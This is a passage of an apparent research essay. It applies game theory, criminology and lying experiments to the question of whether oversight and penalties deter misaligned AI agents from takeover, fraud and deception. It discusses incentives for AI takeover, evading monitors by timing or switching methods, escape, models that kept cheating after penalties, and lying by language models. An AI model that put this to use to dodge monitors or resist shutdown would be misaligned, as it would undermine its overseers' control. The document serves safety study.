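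The algebra supports part of this. If takeover is certain to succeed, for any fixed chance of shutdown above zero and any finite cost, a patient enough AI gains by confronting. Saklakov also states a proposition that almost any misaligned AI has this incentive, but his own figures contradict it. An AI with a discount factor of 0.5 and a 50% chance of shutdown per step loses by confronting even when *C* is zero. The proposition rests on a theorem about agents that avoid being switched off, but that theorem doesn't account for what an AI gives up to avoid shutdown in this model.

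The meaning of *p* matters more for deterrence. It is the chance that humans shut down an AI that has obeyed them, so it isn't a penalty for misbehaviour. The table applies Saklakov's formulas to smaller values of *p*, with *γ* still at 0.99. The last column drops his assumption that takeover always succeeds, and assumes that humans shut down an AI whose attempt fails.

| Chance of shutdown per step | Value of obeying | AI confronts if cost is below | Chance of success needed if confronting costs nothing |
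|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50.25 | 48.75 | 51% |
| 0.1% | 91.0 | 8.0 | 92% |
| 0.01% | 99.0 | never confronts | never confronts |
| 0 | 100 | never confronts | never confronts |

When obedient AIs face no risk of shutdown, confrontation leaves an AI worse off at every discount factor, because it gives up a step's reward and gets nothing in return. At very low risks, whether confrontation is worthwhile depends on how patient the AI is. With a discount factor *γ* of 0.999, even a 0.01% chance of shutdown justifies a takeover that is certain to succeed and sacrifices little reward. A threat of shutdown deters an AI only to the extent that it depends on what the AI does, so a company that replaces agents arbitrarily gives its honest ones a motive to resist.

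Saklakov then analyzes a game in which humans either trust the AI or shut it down first, and the AI either cooperates or fights. He concludes that there is no stable peace if the AI loses nothing by fighting. The proof is informal and has a gap. He defines trusting the AI as leaving it running, so while humans trust it, *p* is zero and the AI loses by fighting. Mutual trust is then an equilibrium even if the AI is misaligned, because neither side gains by changing its choice alone. Saklakov avoids this result by holding the AI's incentive fixed whatever the humans choose. He also calls shutting the AI down first the humans' dominant strategy, meaning the better choice whatever the AI does, but in his payoff table humans do better by trusting an AI that cooperates. His pessimism would be justified if people couldn't credibly promise to leave an obedient AI alone.

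Patience has opposite effects in the two models. Thompson warns that making AIs short-sighted may backfire, because an impatient ruler plunders, while Saklakov's short-sighted AI doesn't seize power. These claims are compatible because Thompson's AI already has power and is deciding how much to take, whereas Saklakov's is deciding whether to seize it. Short-sightedness may thus make a takeover less likely but more harmful if it happens.

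### Giving an AI something to lose

Under present law, a promise to leave an AI alone is hard to believe. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) notes that AI systems are the property of the companies that build them. If a company has an AI whose goals overlap with its own by 40% and can get a replacement with an overlap of 80%, it has every reason to switch off or reprogram the first. The paper concerns future AIs that can do most human work and carry out long plans. It argues that humans and such AIs would be in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would prefer mutual peace to mutual attack.

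They also explain why merely threatening AIs with punishment would achieve little: an AI that already expects shutdown has hardly anything more to lose. Suppose honest work is worth 60 to the savings agent if it keeps running, but it expects a 90% chance that the company will replace it even if it works honestly. Honest work is then worth 6 (*B*). Detection would only bring the replacement it expects anyway, so its loss from detection (*L*) is zero. If success is worth 100 (*G*), the threshold formula, (*B* + *L*) / (*G* + *L*), gives 6%, and the agent will falsify the accounts at any chance of success above that.

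As a remedy, Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for injuries, as corporations can. An AI could then sell people a cancer treatment in exchange for computing power. Each trade would benefit both sides, and an AI that turned to violence would lose all later trades. It would also have property that a court could take away. If a contract guarantees the savings agent its 60, and the agent would forfeit property worth 100 if caught, the threshold rises from 6% to 80%.

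They reject the simpler proposal of giving AIs a right not to be shut down arbitrarily, because people couldn't credibly promise to keep respecting it as AIs became more capable, and because it would help AIs only at human expense. A small trade is easier to enforce than such a right. They also don't expect humans and AIs to sign a contract not to destroy each other, since whichever side was destroyed couldn't sue over the breach.

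An AI could also use its property to pay for harmful plans. In the twelve-step example, better concealment was enough to make the harmful plan worth more than honest work, and an agent with money could buy that concealment or hire an accomplice. Salib and Goldstein consider the worry that AIs would use contracts to gain power, but judge that the rights would still do more good than harm. That judgement is more plausible for an AI that can sell its work and can't easily win a fight than for one that already has a good chance of taking over.

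A company can raise the value of the benign plan to an AI without waiting for new laws. Carlsmith calls this rewarding cooperation. For example, the company could offer an AI a reward and an amnesty for reporting that it, or another AI, has deliberately underperformed on tests. The company would give the reward only for evidence it could check. If nobody knows what the AI wants, the company could save a copy of it and promise to reward it later, when researchers can understand its motivations better.

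An offer to an AI can work only if the AI believes it. Researchers have sometimes made false offers to AIs in experiments, which gives later systems a reason to doubt real ones. Carlsmith suggests setting up a communication channel that developers never use to deceive. He expects capable AIs to be good at recognising the truth, which would help developers whose offers are sincere.

Offering the AI enough may be harder. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* considers an AI that values every additional unit of resources equally and has a 50% chance of taking over. People would have to offer it more than half of all the resources in the universe to keep it from rebelling. The AI might not believe such an offer, and if people did hand over that much, it might soon be able to seize the rest.

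An AI whose wants are easier to satisfy would accept a much smaller payment. If 1% of the resources gave it everything it wanted, it would prefer a guaranteed 1% to a 50% chance of getting all of them. Carlsmith is most hopeful about AIs like this, and about weaker AIs that have little chance of seizing power. He also warns of a bidding war in which other AIs offer a share of what they would gain by rebelling.

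Rewards also make larger penalties possible, since overseers can't confiscate more than the agent has. Withdrawing a promised payment after detection has the same effect in the threshold formula as a fine of that size, and overseers only need to end the deal to impose it.

### Penalties that fall on someone else

Some penalties do little to set back the agent that chose the harmful plan. Suppose a hundred copies of the savings agent work towards the same goal. If the company catches one copy and shuts it down, the other ninety-nine can take over its work with little loss to the goal. If that loss is 1 instead of 100 and the other numbers stay as in the original example, the threshold falls from 80% to about 60%.

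The company can respond by withdrawing the permissions of all the copies or retraining the model they share. This brings the loss back to 100, as long as no copy is running where the company can't reach it. But a penalty on all the copies also affects those that did nothing wrong. If the copies don't all share the same goals, the penalty raises the risk of shutdown for honest agents, which is the risk that made confrontation attractive in Saklakov's model.

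An agent that cares only about its current task is hard to deter with penalties that come after the task is finished. Suppose such an agent forges an invoice, and the company discovers it a week later and retrains the model. By then the agent has finished its task and lost nothing by its own standards. Retraining may still correct the behavior of later versions, whether or not the agent feared it.

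Legal penalties fall on people and companies, not on AI systems. Salib and Goldstein write that AIs have no rights or duties under current law, and the California frontier AI act they cite regulates the companies. The European Union's AI Act likewise provides for fines on those who supply or use AI systems. A fine therefore deters an AI agent directly only if the agent cares about the company's money.

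Legal sanctions can still deter an AI indirectly, by changing what the company stands to lose. In Thompson's game, a single human player both suffers the theft and decides whether to punish it. In practice, the victim is often someone else. Suppose an agent's fraud costs a customer 1,000 and the company only 5 in lost goodwill, while shutting the agent down would cost the company 200. The company does nothing, and an agent that understands this can expect to keep running. If the law makes the company pay the customer's 1,000 whenever it leaves the agent running, shutdown becomes the cheaper choice and the threat of it becomes credible.

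A badly designed law could lower the agent's chance of being detected. If the company has to pay only when the fraud becomes public, it gains by keeping quiet and may stop looking for evidence. Salib and Goldstein expect any system that relies on human accountability to fail once AIs can operate without human oversight, because the company could no longer carry out its part.

### An AI outside human control

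Some harmful plans would leave nobody able to punish the AI if they succeeded. Sanctions can deter an AI from such a plan only because the attempt might fail. That risk can be enough when the AI has a good alternative. In the earlier table, an obedient AI with a 0.1% chance of shutdown per step would need a 92% chance of success for a takeover to be worth trying, even at zero cost. Carlsmith adds that legal protections can give an AI a reason to cooperate even if people grant them to every AI unconditionally, because a successful takeover would probably destroy the legal order that provides them.

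Deterrence is much weaker once an AI has escaped. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025), a paper on national defence written for the American nuclear weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, argues that deterrence needs an adversary that notices threats, weighs them and changes its behaviour to avoid punishment. It argues that a powerful AI outside human control is unlikely to respond in this way. If the AI can copy itself and secure its own computing power and energy, economic sanctions, legal liability and even physical force may lose their effect.

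This argument makes one claim about the AI's motives and another about people's ability to act against it, and the second is stronger. The AI that Generous and colleagues describe tries to preserve itself, so it has something to lose, and a system able to secure its own energy supply can presumably weigh a threat. But people would lack a way to carry the threat out. Thompson likewise concludes that trying to sanction an AI stronger than any government is never worthwhile.

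The Los Alamos researchers propose studying rogue AI on a machine isolated from all networks, and preparing teams and resources in case one escapes. They also want more secrecy about how people detect malicious behaviour, because developers currently train AIs on public descriptions of those methods. Hiding the methods makes a monitor harder to evade, but if overseers also hide the monitor's existence, it can't deter the AI.

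## Evidence from human offenders and secret organisations

Criminologists have spent decades measuring how people respond to patrols, locks and penalties. AI agents have faced comparable barriers for only a few years, mostly in simulations, so research on people is the largest body of evidence on whether barriers change behaviour. How well this research applies to AI depends on why each barrier works. A lock stops a burglar and a program for much the same reason, but fear of their neighbours' contempt also deters people, and an AI may have no equivalent fear.

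### The certainty of arrest

In *Deterrence* (2013), the criminologist Daniel Nagin reviewed studies of police, prison and the death penalty. Putting more police on the street, or sending them to better-chosen places, consistently reduced crime. Lengthening already long prison sentences had at most a modest effect. In a later chapter, also titled *Deterrence*, Nagin explains that punishment depends on arrest, prosecution, conviction and sentencing, and that nearly all the evidence that certainty deters crime concerns arrest. He therefore concludes that the certainty of arrest deters people more than the severity of the punishment that follows.

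Cities with more crime tend to hire more police, so comparing cities can't show whether more police reduce crime. The studies Nagin finds most convincing instead use sudden changes in policing that were unrelated to the crime rate. In September 1944, German soldiers occupying Denmark arrested the entire Danish police force. Robbery rose sharply, while fraud changed much less. In Washington, police presence around the National Mall rose by about 50%, according to anecdotal evidence, whenever the terrorism alert went from yellow to orange, and crime there fell. Researchers also ran an experiment in Minneapolis, where 3% of addresses and intersections produced half of all calls to the police. They roughly doubled patrols at a random selection of the worst places, and calls about crime fell by 6% to 13%.

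Researchers test whether harsher punishment deters crime by studying people who suddenly face heavier penalties. In Florida, offenders move from juvenile to adult courts at 18, but David Lee and Justin McCrary found no clear drop in offending at that age. Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok studied California's "three strikes" law, under which a third serious conviction meant 25 years or more in prison. People with two strikes had arrest rates about 20% lower than similar people who had been tried for a second strike but convicted of a lesser offence. In a randomised trial on unpaid court fines, the threat of even a short stay in jail strongly encouraged people to pay. Nagin infers that short sentences deter crime, but that lengthening already long ones adds little deterrence.

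The same pattern could hold for an AI that weighs outcomes, because it also follows from the threshold formula, which does not assume human emotions. The AI would need something to lose, as the people with unpaid fines did.

Nagin thinks that police deter crime mainly as sentinels, by being present where someone might otherwise offend. Faster responses to emergency calls did not lead to more arrests, probably because most people call well after the offender has left. The closest equivalent to a sentinel for AI is a monitor that checks an AI's actions before they run. Investigating afterwards should still work better on AI agents than on robbers, since AI agents, unlike robbers, leave a complete log of what they did. The Danish case also suggests that a sentinel has to watch for the right offences, since street patrols did little to prevent fraud, which includes falsifying accounts.

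Policing prevents some robberies by keeping robbers in custody, which criminologists call incapacitation, rather than by deterring them. The economist Mastrobuoni studied police shift changes that made an arrest for robbery 30% less likely. He roughly calculated that incapacitation accounts for two thirds of policing's effect on robberies. Shutting down or retraining an AI can likewise prevent harm, even if the AI never considers the risk of being caught. Mastrobuoni found no evidence that robbers took advantage of the shift changes, but an AI agent that could read its monitor's schedule might well time its actions to avoid being monitored.

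Cullen (2016), in *Toward a Theory of Police Effects*, reports that the criminologists Pickett and Roche see the gap between real and perceived risk as a reason to doubt that extra police deter people by making arrest seem more likely. Even when people's estimate of the risk changes, their behaviour may not. When young men in one American survey reached the age for adult courts, their estimate of the chance of jail for stealing a car rose by 5.2 percentage points, but Randi Hjalmarsson found no convincing effect on the crimes they reported committing. Overseers can tell an AI agent the odds of being caught in its instructions, which is easier than informing a whole city, but the agent still has to believe those odds and act on them.

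The evidence on the speed of punishment is less clear. NSI ranks it below certainty and above severity. Nagin notes that a person who can't avoid prison may reasonably want to get it over with, so even the theory is ambiguous. Hawaii's Project HOPE answered probation violations with immediate but short jail terms, and *Revisiting the effectiveness of HOPE/swift-certain-fair supervision programs* (2024) acknowledges that a later evaluation of the model found negative evidence. For an AI agent that cares only about its current task, though, a penalty has to come before the task ends to deter it.

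In Boston's Operation Ceasefire, police told members of youth gangs that if any member committed serious violence, the whole gang would face every penalty the law allowed. *Focused deterrence can reduce crime*, a review of 50 evaluations of such programmes, found 23% less crime in the targeted groups than in comparison groups. In the nine randomised experiments, the reduction was 16%. A threat to penalise all copies of an AI for what one copy does could similarly deter a copy that counts the others' losses as its own. But gang members can also talk each other out of a shooting, which copies that never communicate can't do.

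### Making crime harder and less rewarding

Situational crime prevention makes a crime harder, riskier or less rewarding, without trying to change the offender's motives. A shop can lock its most expensive bottles in a cabinet, put a guard at the door, or fit clothes with tags that spill ink when a thief removes them. Similarly, in the earlier accounting examples, withholding write access raises effort, sending bank statements to an auditor raises risk, and writing down overpriced stock lowers the reward.

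The usual objection is that such measures only displace crime. In 2009, Rob Guerette and Kate Bowers reviewed 102 evaluations of situational measures that had looked for displacement. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement* breaks down their results by type of displacement. "Wider benefit" here means that crime also fell among places, targets, times, methods or offences the measure did not cover, which criminologists call diffusion of benefits.

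| Kind of shift | Tests | Displacement found | Wider benefit found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | 272 | 23% | 37% |
| Offence | 140 | 26% | 16% |
| Target | 80 | 33% | 24% |
| Method | 49 | 22% | 12% |
| Time | 31 | 36% | 16% |
| All | 572 | 26% | 27% |

In 13 studies that allowed a direct comparison, less crime moved to other places, on average, than was prevented. The percentages are rough because two reviewers recorded only whether the results were "consistent with" displacement or a wider benefit, as the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing explains in an appendix. The rate of displacement may also be higher than measured, because offenders can switch to crimes that people rarely report or that police find hard to detect.

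The favourable total comes from the tests of whether crime moved to another place. Braga (2024), in *Disorder policing to reduce crime*, reports a similar result from 59 tests of policing aimed at disorder, with reductions in crime that spread into the surrounding areas. Without the tests of place, Guerette and Bowers's figures show displacement in 28% of tests and wider benefits in 17%. An AI agent in a company's software can't move to another street, but it can switch records, methods or times, and the human evidence on these is thinner and less encouraging.

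When a crime becomes harder to commit, people often give up because the alternative isn't worth the effort. A casual shoplifter is unlikely to travel to a distant supermarket when the local one improves its security. After street closures and intensive policing at a prostitution market in London, many of the women left the trade. They had entered it because it was an easy way to make money. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing notes that blocking crime can make legitimate ways of meeting the same need more appealing. This parallels the claim that barriers push AI systems towards benign plans.

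But the Center also describes when offenders do move on. Career criminals are more likely to continue than opportunists, and people who want money are more likely to look for another source of it than people who act out of emotion. Offenders also prefer familiar targets and methods, and learning new ones takes time. An AI agent with a revenue target resembles a career criminal who wants money, but it already knows many methods, so trying another may take it a few minutes. Displacement could therefore be much more common among AI agents than the 26% in the table.

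Maheshri and Mastrobuoni (2021), in *The Race Between Deterrence and Displacement*, compared the dates and places of Italian bank robberies over ten years with the dates when banks hired or dismissed guards. A guard made a robbery 35% to 40% less likely, but more robberies at nearby unguarded banks offset over half of that reduction. Robberies did not increase at nearby banks with guards. Similarly, if a company protects its ledger but not its expense claims, an AI agent that would have recorded false savings in the ledger may submit false expenses instead. If the company protects every record that could serve the same purpose, the agent has less reason to switch.

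Hiding which targets are protected can also limit displacement. Maheshri and Mastrobuoni cite research on tracking devices in cars. Where thieves couldn't see which cars had the devices, thefts fell for cars with and without them. In Mexico, where the devices were visible, thieves appeared to turn to unprotected cars. The same could hold for an AI that weighs risk. If a company announces that it audits some records but keeps secret which ones, the AI can't avoid the audit by choosing a different record.

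### When offenders change how they offend

The sociologist Jack Gibbs introduced the term *restrictive deterrence* in 1975 to describe offenders cutting back on a crime to lower their risk of punishment. Later criminologists extended it to offenders who change how they commit the crime. A drug dealer might sell less often, carry smaller amounts or refuse to serve strangers, without considering quitting. Similarly, a study that Maheshri and Mastrobuoni cite reports that some oil pollution in the North Sea moved from day to night when aircraft began to look for spills.

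Restrictive deterrence requires only an agent that weighs risk and can choose how much harm to do, so it could easily occur in AI. Suppose that each invented saving is worth 30 to the savings agent and takes three steps. If overseers catch the agent at any step, it loses all its gains and another 100. If the risk of being caught is 2% per step, the agent does best by inventing 13 savings. At 4% it does best with five, at 8% with one, and at 10% with none.

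The company has cut the number of false savings from 13 to one by making its monitor four times as likely to catch each step. But the chance that it catches the agent at all has fallen from 55% to 22%, because there are fewer steps to catch. A drop in the number of agents caught could therefore mean that agents had become honest or that they had become more careful. Reducing the number of steps may be good enough for false savings, since less fraud remains, but it helps little where a single act does most of the damage, as when an agent publishes a customer database.

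A change of method can leave overseers worse off. The simulated coffee traders, for example, switched to prices that were harder to call a violation. Similarly, some language models have kept cheating after training penalised them for mentioning the cheating in their reasoning.

### What secrecy costs an organisation

Psychologists can measure the effort of concealment in one person by timing how long they take to tell a lie. In groups of offenders, that effort shows in how large the group grows and who talks to whom.

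In *Organization of Illegal Markets*, the economist Reuter (1985) examined what happens to firms when their product becomes illegal. His argument is theoretical but agrees with his earlier field study of illegal gambling in New York. Illegal businesses tend to be small and short-lived, and they compete more than they collude. Police may seize their assets or imprison their staff, and no court will enforce their contracts. Reuter particularly emphasises the difficulty of getting credit. A bookmaker can't show a bank audited records, so he can't borrow money to expand.

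An agent that misuses its employer's computers needs no loan, so this limit on growth doesn't affect it. An AI that had escaped its developer and wanted to rent computing power would be more like the bookmaker, with no records to show a lender and no way to sue a supplier who took its money and delivered nothing. But it could pay in advance or find a person willing to sign for it.

Price-fixing requires rival companies to coordinate in secret. Geis, in *White Collar Crime*, describes the sentencing of American electrical equipment executives, including several vice-presidents of General Electric and Westinghouse, in Philadelphia in February 1961. According to OpenScienceASAP's *Review of "The Social Organization of Conspiracy"*, the case involved 40 manufacturers and more than 20 product lines. In 1993, Wayne Baker and Robert Faulkner used archival records to reconstruct who had communicated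 with whom in three of the conspiracies. They found that a person's place in the network helped to predict the verdict, the sentence and the fine.

Baker and Faulkner concluded that the need for concealment had shaped these price-fixing networks more than the need for efficiency. The conspirators in switchgear and transformers had little information to exchange and kept their contacts few and scattered. Turbines were more complicated to price, and the people fixing those prices worked through a central group. AI agents that conspire would face the same problem if they had to exchange messages that a monitor could read, because a complicated plan needs more messages and each one could become evidence.

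How much efficiency a group gives up for secrecy depends partly on its deadline. *The Efficiency/Security Trade-off in Criminal Networks* (Morselli, Giguère and Petit, 2007) compared a terrorist network with a drug-trafficking network. The traffickers expected to be paid soon, so they kept the people doing the work close together around a core. The terrorists could wait longer for a single attack, and their network had no such core. An AI should also find it easier to hide when it has more time. For example, it could spread suspicious transactions over three years, but not if it had to reach a revenue target in 30 days.

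Morselli and Petit (2007), in *Law-Enforcement Disruption of a Drug Importation Network*, used intercepted communications to follow a Montreal network for two years. Police seized 11 shipments but arrested nobody until the end, so the traffickers had to keep adapting while police listened. The network became less centralised, and different people became important to it. Morselli and Petit suggest that this flexibility, which criminologists usually treat as a sign of resilience, may have contributed to the network's downfall under intensive control. Overseers could use a comparable tactic on an AI by blocking its harmful attempts while leaving it running under observation. Each new attempt would give them more evidence, provided that they could contain the AI in the meantime.

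### Where AI agents differ from human offenders

Like the survey of fraud cases, the studies of secret organisations mostly cover people whom the authorities caught, so they don't show how much secrecy hinders a successful conspiracy. The policing studies have less of this problem because most of them count reported crimes instead of convicted offenders. However, they still omit unreported crimes, which is a serious gap for anyone interested in falsified accounts.

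Much of what deters people may also not apply to an AI. Nagin suggests that the certainty of being caught matters so much partly because an arrest can bring censure from friends and family and the loss of a job or social standing, whatever the court decides. These informal consequences can be far worse than the legal ones. An AI agent has no family, and a new copy of it may start work soon afterwards without anyone holding the old one's record against it. Developers can train an AI to avoid deceiving people, which may restrain it more reliably than embarrassment restrains a person. But that restraint would come from the AI's values, so it isn't evidence that the risk of detection deters it.

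Copies of one AI model might conspire more easily than people. *How to Organize Crime* (Baccara and Bar-Isaac, 2006) models a criminal organisation that must decide how widely its members share information. Sharing helps them cooperate but makes the organisation more vulnerable to the police. The best structure is sometimes a hierarchy and sometimes a set of separate cells. If copies of an AI already want the same thing and can predict one another's choices, they may need to share much less to cooperate. They also have no profits to divide and no recruits to vet. Estimates based on Reuter's small firms and Baker and Faulkner's thin networks would then overstate how much secrecy hinders AI copies.

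That argument assumes the copies share a goal. Copies with different instructions may pursue different goals, and a plan that involves another company's model needs that model to agree. In the coffee traders' case, Claude Sonnet 5.5 refused. Copies working on the same task also have to divide it up, usually by leaving messages somewhere, as OpenAI's agents did on their improvised message board.

Similarity among conspirators can also work against them. Prosecutors have to persuade human price-fixers one at a time, and each has different reasons to stay silent. A developer can make the same offer to thousands of copies of a model, and if it persuades one copy to report the plan, it will probably persuade many others.

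## Experiments on the effort of lying in people and language models

A lone liar has no accomplices to coordinate but still has to control what they say, and psychologists have tried to measure how hard that is. An AI agent with a cover story faces the same task. If the task takes enough effort, the honest plan may be better for the agent even when no monitor raises an alert.

In *Lying Takes Time*, Suchotzki, Verschuere and colleagues give several reasons to expect lying to be hard work. A liar has to make up an answer instead of retrieving it from memory, and has to keep the truth in mind without letting it slip out. Each new statement also has to fit the liar's earlier ones and what the listener already knows.

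### How many statements a lie has to fit

Suppose the savings agent has invented its $40,000 freight saving, and an auditor asks it ten questions about the company's costs. Any two of its answers could contradict each other. Ten answers form 45 pairs, and a hundred form 4,950. In general, *n* statements form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so ten times as many statements make about a hundred times as many pairs. An agent that negotiated a real discount doesn't need to check any of these pairs, because accurate descriptions of the same events can't contradict each other.

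Checking pairs of statements for contradictions isn't enough, because three statements can conflict even when any two of them could be true together. For example, the agent could claim that the freight budget was $100,000, that the company spent $60,000 of it, and that $80,000 is left. A hundred statements form 161,700 groups of three.

These numbers overstate the work if the agent lies about only one thing. When one answer in a hundred is false, 4,851 of the pairs consist of two true answers, and only 99 include the false one. Most of those 99 pair the freight bill with something unrelated, such as the office rent. Even with five false answers, fewer than a tenth of the pairs contain a lie. A small lie among true answers therefore takes little work to keep consistent, as with the single false running time in the comparison of algorithms.

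The lying agent can also avoid comparing its answers with one another by writing a complete false ledger once and answering every question from it, much as an honest agent answers from the real one. Its work then grows with the number of questions rather than the number of pairs of answers. Software can store the false version in a file, but people find this method difficult because they have to hold that version in their heads.

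The false ledger still has to match outside records, such as the carrier's copy of the invoice. The consistency argument is therefore strongest when the questions range widely and the person asking has independent records, and weakest when the agent decides what to report and nobody follows up.

### Timing lies in people

A 2017 meta-analysis by Suchotzki and colleagues combined the results of 114 studies, with 3,307 participants in total. Each study used a computer to compare how quickly the same people lied and told the truth. In one common task, the Sheffield lie test, participants see a yes-or-no question on a screen, such as whether they bought a newspaper that day, and a colour signals whether to lie or answer truthfully.

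Lies took 115 milliseconds longer than true answers on average. The gap ranged from 49 milliseconds in tests where people denied recognising something to 180 milliseconds in the Sheffield test. After a correction for studies that probably went unpublished, the average gap was 1.05 times the standard deviation of the gap across people. If people's gaps follow a bell curve, about 85% of people were slower when they lied.

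Two earlier meta-analyses of lying in interviews had found almost no difference in response times between lies and truthful answers. Suchotzki and colleagues attributed this to poor measurement, since the interviewers often used stopwatches, asked few questions and didn't press people to answer at once. This could reasonably explain why the studies missed a difference of a tenth of a second, but it also means that the delay is small enough to be lost among the ordinary pauses of a conversation. An AI agent writing a monthly report is under even less time pressure than a person in an interview.

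People can also hide the effort of lying. Suchotzki and colleagues analysed 17 studies in which researchers had told participants how the test worked or how to beat it, for example by slowing down their truthful answers. The gap in response time between lies and truthful answers fell to about an eighth of a standard deviation, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Lying may have been just as hard for these participants, but their response times no longer showed it.

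Williams, Bott and colleagues (2013), in *Telling Lies*, used a much simpler task to find out which part of lying takes the extra time. Students saw a coloured square and either named its colour or named a different one. When only two colours were possible, students had only one lie available, and telling it took 53 milliseconds longer than telling the truth. With three possible colours, they had to choose between two lies, and the gap grew to 129 milliseconds. The extra colour did not slow down their truthful answers. So in this task, choosing a lie took at least as long as holding back the truth.

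Most of this research measures lies that an experimenter has ordered. Williams and colleagues also let students choose whether to lie. In their first experiment, lies took 64 milliseconds longer than truthful answers when students followed instructions, but only 3 milliseconds longer when they chose. In the second, which added an on-screen reminder of the choice, the differences were 94 and 62 milliseconds. The difference in the second experiment was smaller for chosen answers mainly because students took longer to tell the truth by choice than on instruction. The researchers suggest that anyone who has considered both options has to suppress the one they reject, even if it is the lie. An AI agent that weighs a false account against a true one may be in a similar position, so experiments with ordered lies could overstate the extra work of its lies.

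### What practice changes

A cover story usually has to last for more than one answer, which gives the liar a chance to practise. *Learning to Lie* (Van Bockstaele, Verschuere and colleagues, 2012) tested whether practice helps by giving the Sheffield test to 42 students in three groups of 14. Everyone began and ended with equal numbers of lies and truths. In the training between, one group lied three-quarters of the time, another half the time, and the third a quarter of the time.

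The researchers produced these proportions by varying how often each group lied on half of the questions. During training, the first group always lied on this practised half and the third always told the truth. On the other questions, every group lied and told the truth equally often throughout. The table gives how much longer a lie took than a truthful answer, in milliseconds.

| Group | Other questions: before | Other questions: during | Other questions: after | Practised questions: before | Practised questions: after |
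|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lied often | 222 | 53 | 180 | 111 | 24 |
| Lied half the time | 148 | 145 | 171 | 226 | 131 |
| Lied rarely | 163 | 239 | 127 | 189 | 269 |

While the first group was lying often, lying became easier for them even on questions where they told the truth half the time. That advantage disappeared when the training ended, and only the particular lies they had repeated seem to have stayed easier. Even this is less certain than it looks in the table, because the groups were small and the change in response times on the practised questions was not statistically significant, although the change in errors was.

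*When deception becomes easy* (Van Bockstaele, Wilhelm and colleagues, 2015) examined a simpler explanation for the 2012 result. Switching between any two tasks slows people down, and someone who lies most of the time rarely has to switch from truth to lie. The experiment had 121 participants and kept the amount of switching the same for all groups on the questions used to compare them. Lying still raised the error rate less for people who lied often (1.5 percentage points) than for people who lied rarely (7.2 points). But it slowed all the groups by similar amounts, so some of the time saved in the 2012 experiment may have come from less switching.

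Practice at a different task might also make lying easier, but the evidence is better for practising specific lies. In *Assessing the impact of previous experience on lie effects*, Mazzuca, Benassi and colleagues (2021) trained people to press the left key when a shape appeared on the right, and the right key when it appeared on the left. After the training, the extra time they needed for a lie was 392 milliseconds, down from 584. But it also fell from 539 to 418 milliseconds in a group with no training, and the difference between the groups was not significant in the researchers' fuller statistical model. Mazzuca and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which the extra time disappeared after people told 360 additional lies and tried to answer faster.

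An auditor should ask questions a liar hasn't rehearsed if the liar finds those harder to answer. Suchotzki and colleagues cite experiments in which unexpected questions demanded more mental effort from liars than from honest people and made the liars easier to catch. The same approach might work on an AI agent that had prepared answers about a forged invoice but not about which lorry made the delivery. The agent could quickly invent a lorry, but the auditor could check its answer against the carrier's records.

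All these tasks make honesty very easy, because the participants already know the truth. Some theories predict that lying will be easier when the truth is less accessible. In one that Van Bockstaele and colleagues describe, Information Manipulation Theory II, the effort of lying or telling the truth depends on how readily the person can retrieve what they need from memory, so lying can take less work if the lie comes to mind more easily than the truth. The savings agent is a more extreme case, because it has no real savings to report until it finds some, which took 26 hours longer than faking them in the earlier illustration. The response-time experiments measure the effort of telling a lie when people already know the truth, which is only a small part of the difference between finding real savings and faking them.

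### Counting reasoning tokens

In *Reasoning-Token Spikes Under Prompted Untruthful Responses in Large Language Models*, Morales, Dominik and colleagues (2026) treated the number of tokens a model produces while reasoning before it answers as a counterpart to human response time. They gave three models 210 four-option multiple-choice questions. Some required applying a rule to a case, some were about what most people think, and some were about what a person should do.

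The researchers instructed the model to play a truth-teller, a liar, or someone who speaks without regard for the truth. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt called this last kind of speech "bullshit". The models answered correctly at least 99.9% of the time as truth-tellers and incorrectly 96% to 98% of the time as liars. The researchers excluded answers that didn't follow these two instructions from their comparison. The first two columns of results in the table show the reduction in reasoning tokens when the model told the truth.

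| Model | Compared with lying | Compared with ignoring the truth | Correct answers when ignoring the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-e4b | 10.3% | 9.4% | 11.9% |
| Qwen-3.5-9b | 68.0% | 75.3% | 41.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 50.9% | 51.8% | 76.1% |

GPT-OSS thus used about twice as many reasoning tokens to lie as to answer truthfully, and Qwen about three times as many. Gemma's 10.3% reduction when telling the truth excludes runs in which it produced no reasoning, which made up 28% of its truth-telling runs but only 6% of its lying runs. Counting those runs as zero tokens would bring the reduction to roughly a third.

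Some of the reasoning text resembles the process psychologists describe in people. In these passages, a model identifies the correct option, rules it out, and chooses among the other three, sometimes by comparing how convincing they sound. Morales and colleagues present the passages only as anecdotes and did not count how often they occurred. The format may also inflate the gap, because each question had one true answer and three false ones. The students in Williams and colleagues' study slowed down when they had just two lies to choose from. Repeating the experiment with two options per question would show how much of the extra reasoning comes from choosing a lie.

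The results for the instruction to ignore the truth cast more doubt on this account. Gemma and GPT-OSS used about as many tokens with this instruction as when lying, and Qwen used 29% more. Morales and colleagues had expected it to produce the least reasoning, since a speaker who doesn't care about the truth doesn't need to work it out or hold it back. If holding back the truth were the main source of the extra work, the models should have needed much less reasoning with this instruction.

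GPT-OSS's result is the hardest to reconcile with the theory. When told to ignore the truth, it gave the correct answer about three times in four, yet its reasoning was about twice as long as when it played a truth-teller. Suppressing the truth seems unlikely to explain most of the extra length. Gemma's result is less informative because the model seems to have avoided the truth, much as a liar would. It was correct only 11.9% of the time, well below the 25% expected from random guessing.

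Morales and colleagues discuss other explanations for the extra tokens used in both untruthful roles. The models may have spent tokens working out what a liar or a bullshitter would do, since these roles are less familiar than answering correctly. The instructions also conflicted with the models' training to be honest, and Qwen's reasoning sometimes raised the possibility that the role was a test of its safety rules. Every question also included an instruction to think carefully, which conflicts with not caring whether the answer is true. The experiment can't separate these possibilities from the effort of lying. An agent that lied to reach its own goal wouldn't have to interpret an assigned role, so it would avoid that part of the extra work.

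Playing a liar on instruction also differs from deceiving someone. The models had nothing to gain from a false answer, they misled nobody, and no later question tested their answers. Morales and colleagues cite Taylor and Bergen, who found that four models, including GPT-OSS, reasoned longer when they misrepresented their own actions without being told to deceive. That behavior is closer to an agent's cover story than lying on instruction is. But a model might both reason longer and lie more often in difficult situations, so the longer reasoning doesn't by itself mean that the lie took more work.

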